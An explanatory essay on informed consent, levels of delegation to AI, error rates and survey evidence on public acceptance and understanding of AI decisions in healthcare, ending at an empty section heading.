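# Informed consent and public understanding when AI makes life-and-death decisions

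## What is being handed over, and what makes consent informed?

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, after learning and understanding what matters to the choice. The idea developed in medicine and medical research. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) dates the American legal duty to the early 1960s, when courts began to accept that a doctor could be liable for not telling a patient the risks and benefits of a treatment. The doctrine assumed that a human professional would propose something and the patient would agree or refuse.

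Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, fit awkwardly into that picture. They estimate which patients on a ward are getting worse, read scans and brake cars, and in some settings they act before anyone has checked. The person affected often does not know that a system is involved. When Bruce (2026) canvassed health leaders in September for *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*, they still disagreed about whether hospitals should mention the AI at all.

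### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output settle a decision, either outright or because nobody effectively checks it. It comes in degrees. At the low end, the system only advises, for example by showing a score or warning that the clinician can use or ignore. With approval, a person must accept each output before anything happens. With a default, the output takes effect unless someone overrides it. At the high end, the system acts alone, and people review the results later or not at all.

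Approval and default can look alike on paper, since a human makes the final decision in both. But when a doctor is too tired or busy to pay attention, a treatment that needs approval is delayed, while a default treatment goes ahead.

*CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's (AMA's) guide to wording the codes that American doctors use for medical services, draws similar distinctions. An editorial panel revised it in May 2026. "Assistive" software presents clinically relevant data without a score or conclusion. "Augmentative" software computes something new, such as a risk score. "Autonomous" software draws a conclusion, at one of three levels. A clinician must implement or reject each Level I recommendation. Level II software must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it starts, for example by sending an alert. Level III software starts an action that continues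 unless a clinician intervenes, and the AMA expects doctors to review the software's performance, typically over many interventions. Because "autonomous" includes recommendations that need a doctor's approval, a patient would learn little from the word alone about who decides.

A depth-of-anaesthesia monitor shows a reading that the anaesthetist uses in judging the dose, while a closed-loop system takes the same kind of reading and sets the dose itself. *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care* (Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2025) classes the monitor as decision support and the closed loop, then still experimental, as decision-making. Other highly autonomous systems are already in use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration let a company market IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. According to Cohen, the device either refers the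 patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the image. In Utah, a pilot project uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, over the objections of physician associations, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026).

Approval can also be a formality. Shaw and colleagues mention software that examines a normal heart tracing and predicts that the patient will later develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The usual response to atrial fibrillation is lifelong anti-clotting medicine, which raises the risk of bleeding. A doctor signs the prescription, but she has never seen the irregular rhythm and cannot verify the prediction, so she can only choose whether to trust the software. If she signs, she is delegating the decision without an effective check.

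Defaults vary in strength, and a recommendation can become harder to reject without any change to the software. Cohen points out that a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation might have to record the disagreement, consult a colleague, or make the case to a committee of experts. An insurer might leave the doctor free to choose but pay only for what the software recommended.

### From an alert to an order

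Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids at once. Hart examined the woman, found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and warned that her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse, citing the alert, told him to go ahead anyway. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered a different treatment.

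The alert first appeared on the screen as advice. It became a default because the protocol attached a treatment to it. Once the charge nurse had heard the objection and repeated the instruction, the option to override it was gone, and for a few minutes the software's output determined what would happen to the patient. The software had not changed, and nothing required anyone to announce a new policy to the staff or the patient. The decision returned to human hands because one nurse was willing to disobey and a doctor happened to be within earshot.

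This is Hart's account. The hospital would not discuss the case with Scientific American, but said it regards AI as a tool that supports its care teams' judgement and does not supersede it. The press reports disagree about how the case ended. Scientific American reports that the doctor ordered dopamine, to raise blood pressure without adding fluid, while Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports a slow infusion of fluids. They agree on what matters here, which is that the flag led to a protocol and the protocol led to an instruction.

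A nurse at UC Davis Health in California and the hospital disagree about whether its sepsis alerts are advice or a strong default. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the nurse, Melissa Beebe, said she would have needed a physician's approval to override an alert and could have faced discipline had she been wrong. She drew the patient's blood against her own judgement, and the test was negative. The hospital answered that such protocols are recommended, not required, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care. A patient who asked how much the software influenced their care would presumably get the hospital's version.

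### The elements of informed consent

The usual analysis divides consent into five elements, which Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) set out and then criticise in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. Competence is the ability to perform a task, in this case deciding about a particular treatment. Someone may be competent to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated one, or competent next week but not today. Disclosure is telling the person the relevant facts. Comprehension is what the person can then correctly state or use, which may be much less than they feel they understand. Voluntariness means that nobody else controls the choice. The last element is the act of consenting. Some writers call it a decision and some leave it out, but Faden and Beauchamp argue that it has to be an authorisation.

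Faden and Beauchamp object to treating this list as a definition because it gives disclosure too much weight. A physician who needs an operation may already understand it without anyone explaining it. They define informed consent as a patient intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. They require substantial rather than complete understanding so that ordinary patients can meet the standard.

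Authorising something means more than going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders with a schoolchild who submits to a spanking from the principal, and who has not given permission for anything. A person who authorises an act knowingly gives someone else the right to perform it and takes on some responsibility for what follows. If a hospital's admission form included a line about "advanced analytic tools", a patient who signed it on the way to a bed would have assented to something, but it would be a stretch to say that she had authorised software to influence her treatment.

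The signature might still be legally valid. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation from consent that satisfies an institution's rules, and either can occur without the other. They cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not. They also imagine a well-informed nineteen-year-old who chooses to give her injured twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not legally valid. They think the rules should be judged by how often they produce autonomous authorisation, though they accept that cost and efficiency also matter.

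Doctors have tended to equate consent with disclosure. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement. In response to a related question, 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Attitudes may well have changed in the more than forty years since, but the same habit would be easy to carry over to AI, where a notice on the wall could be mistaken for consent.

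A person who understands the facts may still be unable to act on them. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that robots with faces, gestures and apparent feelings trigger social instincts that people may be unable to resist, however much they know about the machine. This argument has little bearing on a risk score, but it applies in part to Sofiya, the AI agent with a "soft-spoken, calming" voice that phones heart patients at Mount Sinai in New York before a stenting procedure. Berzuk and colleagues think, however, that physical robots affect people more strongly than virtual agents do.

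### Consent to a treatment and consent to the chooser

Cohen asks the reader to imagine a man with prostate cancer. His doctor recommends surgery over active surveillance and carefully explains the benefits and risks, including incontinence and erectile dysfunction. She does not mention that she reached the recommendation using a machine learning system that analysed his age, tumour size and the rest of his record. The man agrees to the surgery. The question is whether, in consenting to the treatment, he also consented to how the doctor, or the system, chose it.

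Faden and Beauchamp call it "a matter of indifference" where a proposal originates, so long as the patient authorises it autonomously. On one reading, this means it hardly matters to informed consent whether the proposal comes from a doctor or an AI. Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and recent patients, and nobody expects them to list these sources.

The law on surgeons points the other way. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, which Cohen discusses, a patient signed a consent form naming one urologist, and two of that doctor's partners performed the operation. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in 1983 that a patient has a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required consent before a surgeon lets a non-doctor perform significant portions of an operation. In both cases, the patient had agreed to the procedure but not to the person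 performing it. Cohen doubts that the analogy extends easily to software, since the cases concern performing surgery rather than recommending it, but he finds it stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the software's recommendation.

That suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. If the doctor has weighed the software's suggestion and can defend it, and the patient can weigh it too, it matters less that the suggestion came from software. If the software's output decides the treatment, the patient's agreement to the treatment does not cover letting the software choose it, and somebody would have to ask for that permission separately. Faden and Beauchamp allow for a similar permission, in which a patient may autonomously authorise a physician to make every treatment decision. The patient must know, though, that they are handing over those decisions.

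Consent to treatment does not protect a patient when the decision is to withhold treatment. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a painful spinal condition, wanted a procedure that his doctor had recommended. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, denied part of it, a steroid injection, three times. Magnuson says he learned only at the third denial that AI had made the decision (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). Whether or not he is right that AI decided, he had no treatment to refuse, and the only consent that could have helped him was consent to who or what made the decision.

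### What an error rate means

Anyone asked to accept such a system will want to know how often it is wrong, and the answer is easy to misread. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are deteriorating. The base rate, which is how common the condition is before any test or prediction, is therefore 2 percent. The hospital's system has a sensitivity of 90 percent, so it flags 90 percent of the patients who are deteriorating. Its specificity is also 90 percent, so it leaves 90 percent of the others unflagged.

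| Invented example | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system flags 116 people, and 18 of them are in danger. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really have the condition, is 18/116, or about 16 percent. It misses two patients. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

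Here that gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16 percent. False alarms outnumber true ones because the healthy group is so much larger. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating, the same system produces 180 true flags and 80 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 69 percent. A vendor could truthfully quote "90 percent" in both places. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because useless software that never flagged anyone would still be right about 980 of the 1,000 patients in the first example.

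Hospitals can often adjust how readily a system raises an alarm. Suppose a stricter setting lowers sensitivity to 80 percent and raises specificity to 95 percent. False alarms fall from 98 to 49, but missed patients rise from two to four. Statistics can't determine which setting is right, so someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient.

Real figures from the bedside are harder to find. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. This is his impression rather than a count, and Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. If Mitchell is right, the positive predictive value is around 50 percent, far better than in the invented hospital. He still objects, because policy requires staff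 to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk.

The harm an error causes depends on how much is delegated to the system. If the system only advises, 98 false alarms lead to unnecessary checks, but if it acts alone, they lead to unnecessary treatment. A correct flag can also lead to harm. The woman in Henderson may well have had sepsis, but the standard fluids could still have been dangerous because of her kidneys.

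### Three parties

Three groups judge a system like this one: the people it makes decisions about, the wider public, and the investors who fund its development. They have different things at stake, so they can disagree even when they all read the numbers correctly.

Patients bear the physical consequences of the decision. In the hypothetical hospital, 18 patients may get help sooner, 98 may undergo unnecessary tests or treatment, and two may be falsely reassured. Each patient lives with their own result, not the average over a thousand people. Patients can also lose out when a hospital doesn't use a good system, and Shaw and colleagues suggest that perhaps they should be told about that too.

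An AI system's average results affect the public as a whole. The public gains if fewer people die or care gets cheaper, and loses if nurses spend their shifts responding to false alarms. It also includes bystanders, such as a pedestrian in front of a car whose software somebody else bought.

An investor gains when hospitals buy the product. An ordinary shareholder can lose no more than the amount invested and, unlike a patient, can spread the risk over many companies. Harm to patients affects the investor indirectly, through lawsuits, recalls and cancelled contracts. Many people belong to more than one group. For example, a patient's pension fund may own shares in the company whose software monitors her.

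In 2023, UC Davis Health began testing a chest-worn sensor called BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit. It stopped after about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. Patients on the unit needed someone to notice quickly when something was wrong, and by Beebe's account the nurses were doing so before the device.

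## How do non-experts judge whether AI should decide?

People who answer surveys about medical AI rarely have any experience of the system they are judging, unlike UC Davis Health, which ran a trial of the BioButton. They read a few sentences about an imaginary system and say whether they would accept it, so their answers depend heavily on what they already believe about machines.

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when someone prefers a human decision-maker to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Rejecting an algorithm that performs worse is sensible, so it doesn't count as aversion. The best-known explanations come from experiments published between 2015 and 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, when participants were more likely to picture a "computer" or a statistical formula.

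### Reasons for refusing a machine

In the nine studies reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), participants objected to machines making driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because they thought a machine could neither fully think nor feel. They still objected when the decision turned out well. *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* (Dinerstein) describes the medical scenario as an operation to correct paralysis that carried a 5 percent risk of death, and the military one as a drone attack that would injure or kill civilians.

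So a good safety record might not persuade these people. Participants who saw less of a mind in the machine objected more, but this is only a correlation. Some of them may have first disliked the idea of a machine deciding, then rated its mind lower as a result.

People may also care more about recognisable reasoning than about feeling. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between imaginary AI systems of equal accuracy. One kind could not explain its decisions. A second explained them accurately but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. A third, "human-reasoning" kind explained them and approached problems as a thoughtful, informed person would. A clear majority chose human reasoning in 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to care which kind was used for weather forecasts and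 scheduling meetings. The wording somewhat favoured human reasoning, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" and "informed". Participants also could not choose a human instead of an AI.

Patients may also worry that a machine will treat them as an average case. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this worry "uniqueness neglect". In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment. About 40 percent signed up when a doctor would do it, but only a little over a quarter when a computer would, although the students read that both were equally accurate. In later experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the software only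 supported a doctor's decision.

The worry is reasonable, because a sensitivity of 90 percent is an average over many patients. It gives little information about how well the system will work for someone with an unusual body or history, such as the dialysis patient in Henderson. The finding about other people's care also suggests that someone could support a system as a voter but refuse it as a patient without changing their mind about how well it works.

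A third explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people stake a bonus on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a human. One task was to predict business students' performance from their application data. Participants who first watched the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who had seen no forecasts, even if they had watched it beat the human.

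Hospital staff are in much the same position as the people who watched the model, though nobody's life depended on those forecasts. In the previous section's hypothetical hospital, a nurse would probably see several false alarms before seeing the system correctly flag a patient. Patients mostly don't see the errors. If Dietvorst and his colleagues are right, nurses could lose faith in a useful system while patients, who know less about it, remain content.

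Other experiments point the opposite way. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites work from 2019 in which people followed advice more closely when they believed an algorithm had produced it. Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile such results in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies. They found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition was missing, they preferred a human.

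This explains much of the earlier work. Longoni's students were told that accuracy was equal, so the computer had no advantage to offset its impersonality. But both conditions concern people's perceptions, and perceptions of what AI can do have been changing quickly. An experiment from 2018 may be a poor guide to how many people would refuse a machine now, even if their reasons for refusing are the same.

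### Which decisions people would hand over

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults about 100 things a person or organisation might do with AI. Each participant rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each average comes from roughly 70 people. They also ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

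| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Called it risky | Said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 64% |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Performing surgery with no human doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 49% |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 38% |
| Triaging patients in an emergency department | 3.75 | 68% | 46% |
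| Coordinating the response to a natural disaster | 4.41 | 61% | 48% |
| Discovering drugs | 4.89 | 42% | 29% |

Almost everyone called both the driverless car and the robot surgeon risky, yet the car scored a point and a half higher, so risk alone doesn't explain this order. The two differed more on "unnatural," which 63 percent ticked for the surgery and 28 percent for the car.

For uses by organisations, such as hospitals and armies, Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation in which each quality stands for the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1:

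acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

The predicted score for surgery without a doctor is 1.96, close to the actual average of 1.90. Unnaturalness lowers the predicted score by 1.65 points, risk by 1.57 and reduced accountability by 0.49. Accountability therefore matters, but less than a reader of the ethics literature might expect. It has almost no effect for personal uses, which is reasonable enough, because a person who takes a chatbot's advice about their own diet has nobody else to hold responsible.

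The same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings in one sitting, so some probably ticked "unnatural" because they already disliked the idea. Across all 100 items, the five qualities predicted 91 percent of the variation in acceptability, but 47 percent after the researchers corrected for this by averaging the perceptions of supporters and opponents. The list also varies the task and the degree of delegation together. The surgery item specifies that no doctor is present, while the triage item leaves open whether a nurse checks the ranking.

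Fewer patients at a German hospital favoured AI in triage, which means sorting patients by urgency, than in diagnostics or therapy. *Patients' views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 198 people with appointments for MRI scans at University Hospital Aachen between December 2022 and October 2023. Of these, 161 received a version of the questionnaire that asked them to tick the areas in which they favoured AI. In that version, 87 percent ticked diagnostics, 73 percent therapy and 28 percent triage.

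On the narrower items, support fell as AI came closer to deciding what would happen to a patient. For therapy, 65 percent favoured AI as support during procedures and 55 percent for treatment decisions. For triage, 25 percent favoured AI for setting the order in which patients are seen and 17 percent for selecting patients.

The 87 percent were not asking for machines that diagnose alone, either. A separate question offered three ways of combining a doctor and an AI, all with the doctor making the diagnosis. Nearly half of the patients wanted the doctor to consult the AI's result only when unsure, and 19 percent wanted the doctor to always decide independently of it.

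The patients didn't seem to think AI was especially error-prone. Asked who makes more mistakes in diagnosis, 58 percent said doctors and AI make the same number, and 27 percent said doctors make more. Even among the 95 patients who approved of AI in medicine generally, 69 did not favour it for triage.

Baldus and colleagues suggest that people find both triage and AI hard to follow, and that the two uncertainties reinforce each other. They cite research in which about a third of respondents did not know why other patients saw the doctor before them. Patients in Aachen who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to accept AI triage, but the link did not remain after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

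Patients may instead object to a machine deciding who goes first because that means putting one person's claim ahead of another's. Two competent doctors can disagree about that without either making an error, whereas a scan has a correct reading that a biopsy or the passage of time will often reveal. If this is the objection, a better explanation of how triage works won't change patients' minds. The survey results don't show which of these two accounts is right. They also don't separate opposition from doubt, because patients could leave a box unticked for either reason, and 36 percent answered "I don't know" when asked how they felt about AI in medicine.

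People may be more willing to accept AI in moral decisions if humans make the rules and the AI only checks that others follow them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 302 Americans with a story about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. About half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to check that it kept to them. The rest read that it had no standards and needed someone to work them out. Everyone then rated whether an AI or a human would produce the more ethical outcome, on a scale where 100 meant a complete preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 for checking standards and 34.5 for deciding them.

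Both averages are on Everett's side of the midpoint, so although people resisted the AI less when it only checked compliance, they still did not prefer it. In the team's four earlier experiments, separate groups rated either an AI or a human in the checking role, and the AI scored higher each time. In a story about a bank, for example, the AI scored 5.24 out of 7 and the human 4.21. But that story also mentioned that the bank paid its executives according to profits, which gave the human an obvious reason to overlook violations. When people compared the two directly in the last experiment, the AI no longer had an advantage.

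In the checking group, 35 percent said that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent in the deciding group. These explanations bear on Bigman and Gray's account, because a lack of desires may make a machine a bad judge but also means it can't be bribed. A hospital might use software to check whether staff follow the agreed rules for a transplant list, while leaving the rules to people. Patients may not be as relaxed about this as shoppers, since a mistake could mean they don't get a kidney.

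### Accuracy and oversight

When a survey asks about "AI", each person can imagine a different system. A vignette experiment avoids this by describing one in detail and varying the details at random. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) gave 3,030 people in Germany two short descriptions of an AI in a municipal hospital, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. The AI either worked with doctors or made decisions alone and told the patients itself. The descriptions also varied whether it made wrong decisions more often than doctors, less often or equally often, whether doctors could trace its decisions and monitor it constantly, only partly or not at all, and whether costs halved, stayed the same or doubled, which makes 54 versions in total.

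Accuracy mattered most. For diagnosis, a system that erred less often than doctors got about 1.5 points more support on a seven-point scale than one that erred more often. A system that nobody could trace or monitor got 0.86 points less support than one under full supervision. Doubling the costs reduced support by 0.47 points, and letting the AI decide alone reduced it by 0.41. Accuracy explained 10.5 percent of the differences in people's support for diagnostic AI, while autonomy explained no more than 1.3 percent for any outcome the researchers measured.

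Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish experiment, led by Thomas Ploug, in which about 1,000 people chose between three imaginary hospitals that used AI in different ways. The most important factor was whether physicians had ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment planning, followed by whether the system's decisions could be explained and whether anyone had tested it for discrimination. This contrasts with the previous finding, which seems to suggest that the public doesn't insist on a human decision-maker.

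The two results may be compatible. The Danish description explicitly mentioned responsibility, while the German one stated only that the AI made the decisions, so a reader could assume that the hospital would still be responsible for them. The range of options also affects the result. Kühne and colleagues included an AI that was worse than doctors. Hardly anyone would want that option, so including it was bound to make accuracy look important. Autonomy might have mattered more if all the systems had been slightly better than doctors.

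The German respondents made almost no distinction between diagnosis and treatment, unlike the patients in Aachen. Perhaps people rely less on the type of task once they know how accurate the system is and who monitors it. People who considered their own health worse than average were less bothered by an AI that decided alone. The subgroups were small, so this is uncertain, but healthy volunteers may be stricter on behalf of patients than patients are for themselves.

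Using AI doesn't necessarily make a doctor look worse. In a British experiment with 730 adults, which Kühne and colleagues also summarise, people were more satisfied with a doctor who used a diagnostic aid and more likely to recommend that doctor. The aid listed possible diagnoses and suggested a test, so the doctor still did much of the work.

*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) examined the public's view of oversight, using answers from 3,915 people in the Netherlands. On seven-point scales, people were more inclined to agree that more automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (4.8) than that it would be helpful (3.5) or fairer (3.1). The researchers used structural equation modelling, a method that estimates many relationships at once, to see which attitudes and habits went together.

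People with more confidence in doctors' ability to handle AI tended to see automated decisions as more helpful and fairer. The relationship was weak, with standardised coefficients of about 0.12. Someone whose confidence was one standard deviation above average would rate automation about 0.2 points more helpful on the seven-point scale. The survey measured confidence and views of automation at the same time, so it can't show that confidence in doctors came first.

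Westerbeek and colleagues also take the question as a stand-in for meaningful oversight, but it asked only how sure people were that physicians can tell AI-created content from human-created content. A doctor might recognise a computer-written summary at once and still have no way of knowing whether its prediction of atrial fibrillation is right. The researchers conclude that trust in health professionals matters more than trust in the technology, but they did not measure trust in the technology, and familiarity with AI was more closely tied to seeing automation as helpful (0.18) than confidence in doctors was. A safer reading is that some people accept automated decisions partly because they expect a competent doctor to be watching, although average confidence that doctors can identify AI-created content was only 3.1 out of 7.

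### What people do

Hypothetical questions are good for finding out what people object to. Kühne and colleagues randomly assigned the versions that German respondents read, so they can be fairly sure that the differences in wording caused the differences in support. Such questions are much worse at predicting how many patients would accept a system at their own bedside. Nobody in the experiment was in pain or facing a six-hour wait for a human, and refusing the AI had no consequences for them. Respondents also knew how the AI's error rate compared with a doctor's. That comparison changed opinion more than any other feature in the experiment, but it may hardly affect a real patient's choice because patients are seldom told about it.

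Outside experiments, many people already consult AI about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June, in which 34 percent said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all respondents used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Speed was the most common reason, at 28 percent, while 22 percent mentioned that chatbots are cheap or free and 18 percent used them for health matters they were uncomfortable talking about.

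Even among people who were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, 21 percent used chatbots for health. Deciding whether to see a doctor is a kind of triage, and few of the Aachen patients wanted AI to do triage. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered different countries and were almost three years apart. A person using a chatbot can also ignore the answer or ask again, whereas someone in a hospital queue can't do much about their place in it.

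Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases in which people act on an AI's answer in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought of their own. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then books an appointment anyway has not delegated the decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most research measures what people intend to do or say they have done, not how much they rely on AI when a decision matters. The Pew survey has the same limitation. Of the respondents who used chatbots for health information, 47 percent found it extremely or very helpful and 48 percent somewhat helpful, but they did not report what they did with it or whether it was right.

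In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) observed reliance directly, though in a simulation. Participants looked at ambiguous images, judged whether they showed enemy combatants or civilians, and decided whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information about who was in the image. Participants still reversed their judgements in most cases when it disagreed.

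People let a robot's random advice change their decisions about a simulated missile strike. This is overtrust, or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. For anyone who began with better than even odds of being right, following random advice could only make things worse on average. Launching missiles was also close to the bottom of Eriksson and colleagues' list of acceptable uses. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a human always made the final decision in the simulation. But the robot still swayed those humans, which is uncomfortable for hospitals and armies that offer human approval as the safeguard.

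The robot's physical presence and appearance made little difference to how much people trusted it. In the first of two experiments, Holbrook and colleagues found no difference in trust between a robot in the room and one on a screen, which goes against the view of Berzuk and colleagues that physical robots sway people more. In the second, participants trusted the most human-like virtual robot only modestly more than the least human-like one. A hospital therefore probably couldn't prevent overtrust just by making its software look less human.

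People appear more guarded when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants advised by a robot often questioned its authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Some thought the robot was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Those who agreed with its advice tended to give their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

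The difference may lie in the task. Holbrook's participants had to work out what they had seen, and people naturally lean on a second opinion when an image is unclear. The field study's participants were weighing lives against principles, where people are readier to think that a machine has no standing. The evidence also differs, because Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people changed their answers, while the field study's remarks are people's own accounts of their reasoning. None of the field study's participants wrote that they had followed the robot blindly, though someone who had might not describe it that way.

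## How well do people understand AI that decides about them?

A patient can know that her hospital uses AI without knowing what it does, or believe that she understands it and be wrong. Surveys that ask people to rate their own understanding measure only how well people feel they understand the AI, not whether they know it is being used or can answer questions about it correctly. This matters for consent because people who don't know about the AI can't ask about it, and people who wrongly think they understand it see no need to ask.

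### Knowing that AI is involved

In its June 2026 survey on health chatbots, Pew Research Center also asked American adults whether doctors or other healthcare providers had ever used AI in their care. Sixteen percent said yes, 37 percent said no and 46 percent were not sure (*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

Some of the people who said no were probably mistaken. Pew notes that AI is increasingly common in hospitals and doctors' offices, and patients would have had no particular reason to notice that image-reading software had processed their scan or that their ward ran a sepsis alert. The number who were mistaken is unknown because the survey recorded what people believed, not what was in their medical records.

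People with more education were more likely to say yes, but about as likely to be unsure. Among those with a postgraduate degree, 25 percent said yes, 27 percent said no and 48 percent were not sure. Among those who had gone no further than high school, 11 percent said yes, 43 percent said no and 46 percent were not sure. Highly educated people may go to hospitals that use more AI, or they may just find it easier to imagine that a hospital would. Either way, education doesn't seem to tell people whether a hospital uses AI, and only the hospital has that information.

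Pew asked people who said AI had been used in their care how well they understood how it was used. Of these, 22 percent said extremely or very well, 44 percent somewhat well, and 32 percent not too well or not at all. They made up 16 percent of the sample, so only about 3.5 percent of American adults both believe AI has been used in their care and feel they understand its use at least very well.

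Seventy-two percent of people consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI, 16 percent somewhat important, and 7 percent not too important or not important at all. The share who consider it extremely or very important is slightly higher among women (74 percent) than men (68 percent), and among people aged 65 and over (76 percent) than those under 30 (68 percent). It is 67 percent among people with a high school education or less, 75 percent among those with some college or a bachelor's degree, and 70 percent among those with a postgraduate degree.

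About 80 percent of people wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained their lab results. Fewer wanted to know if it took notes during an appointment (72 percent), ordered prescription refills (64 percent) or scheduled appointments (56 percent).

The differences between racial and ethnic groups were larger, and they depended on the question:

| Group | Being told is extremely or very important | Should be told if AI makes a diagnosis | Have little or no say over AI in their care |
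|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75% | 86% | 60% |
| Black | 67% | 64% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 66% | 72% | 40% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 62% | 83% | 42% |

Asian adults were the least likely to call disclosure highly important in general, yet nearly as likely as White adults to want it for a diagnosis. A hospital that relied on the general question could easily misjudge what its patients want. Black adults were noticeably less likely to want disclosure for a diagnosis, partly because some were undecided. Eighteen percent said that nobody needed to tell them, and 15 percent were not sure.

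In the whole sample, 53 percent thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and 33 percent thought they had at least some. While 63 percent wanted more say, 21 percent were comfortable with what they had. There are reasons to doubt that people judged accurately how much say they had. Hispanic adults were more than twice as likely as White adults to report a great deal or quite a bit of say (27 percent against 12 percent), and it would be surprising if hospitals gave them that much more control. White respondents may report less say because they expect more control and notice when they lack it. People who don't know whether AI was used at all also can't easily judge how much say they had over it.

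### Feeling that one understands it

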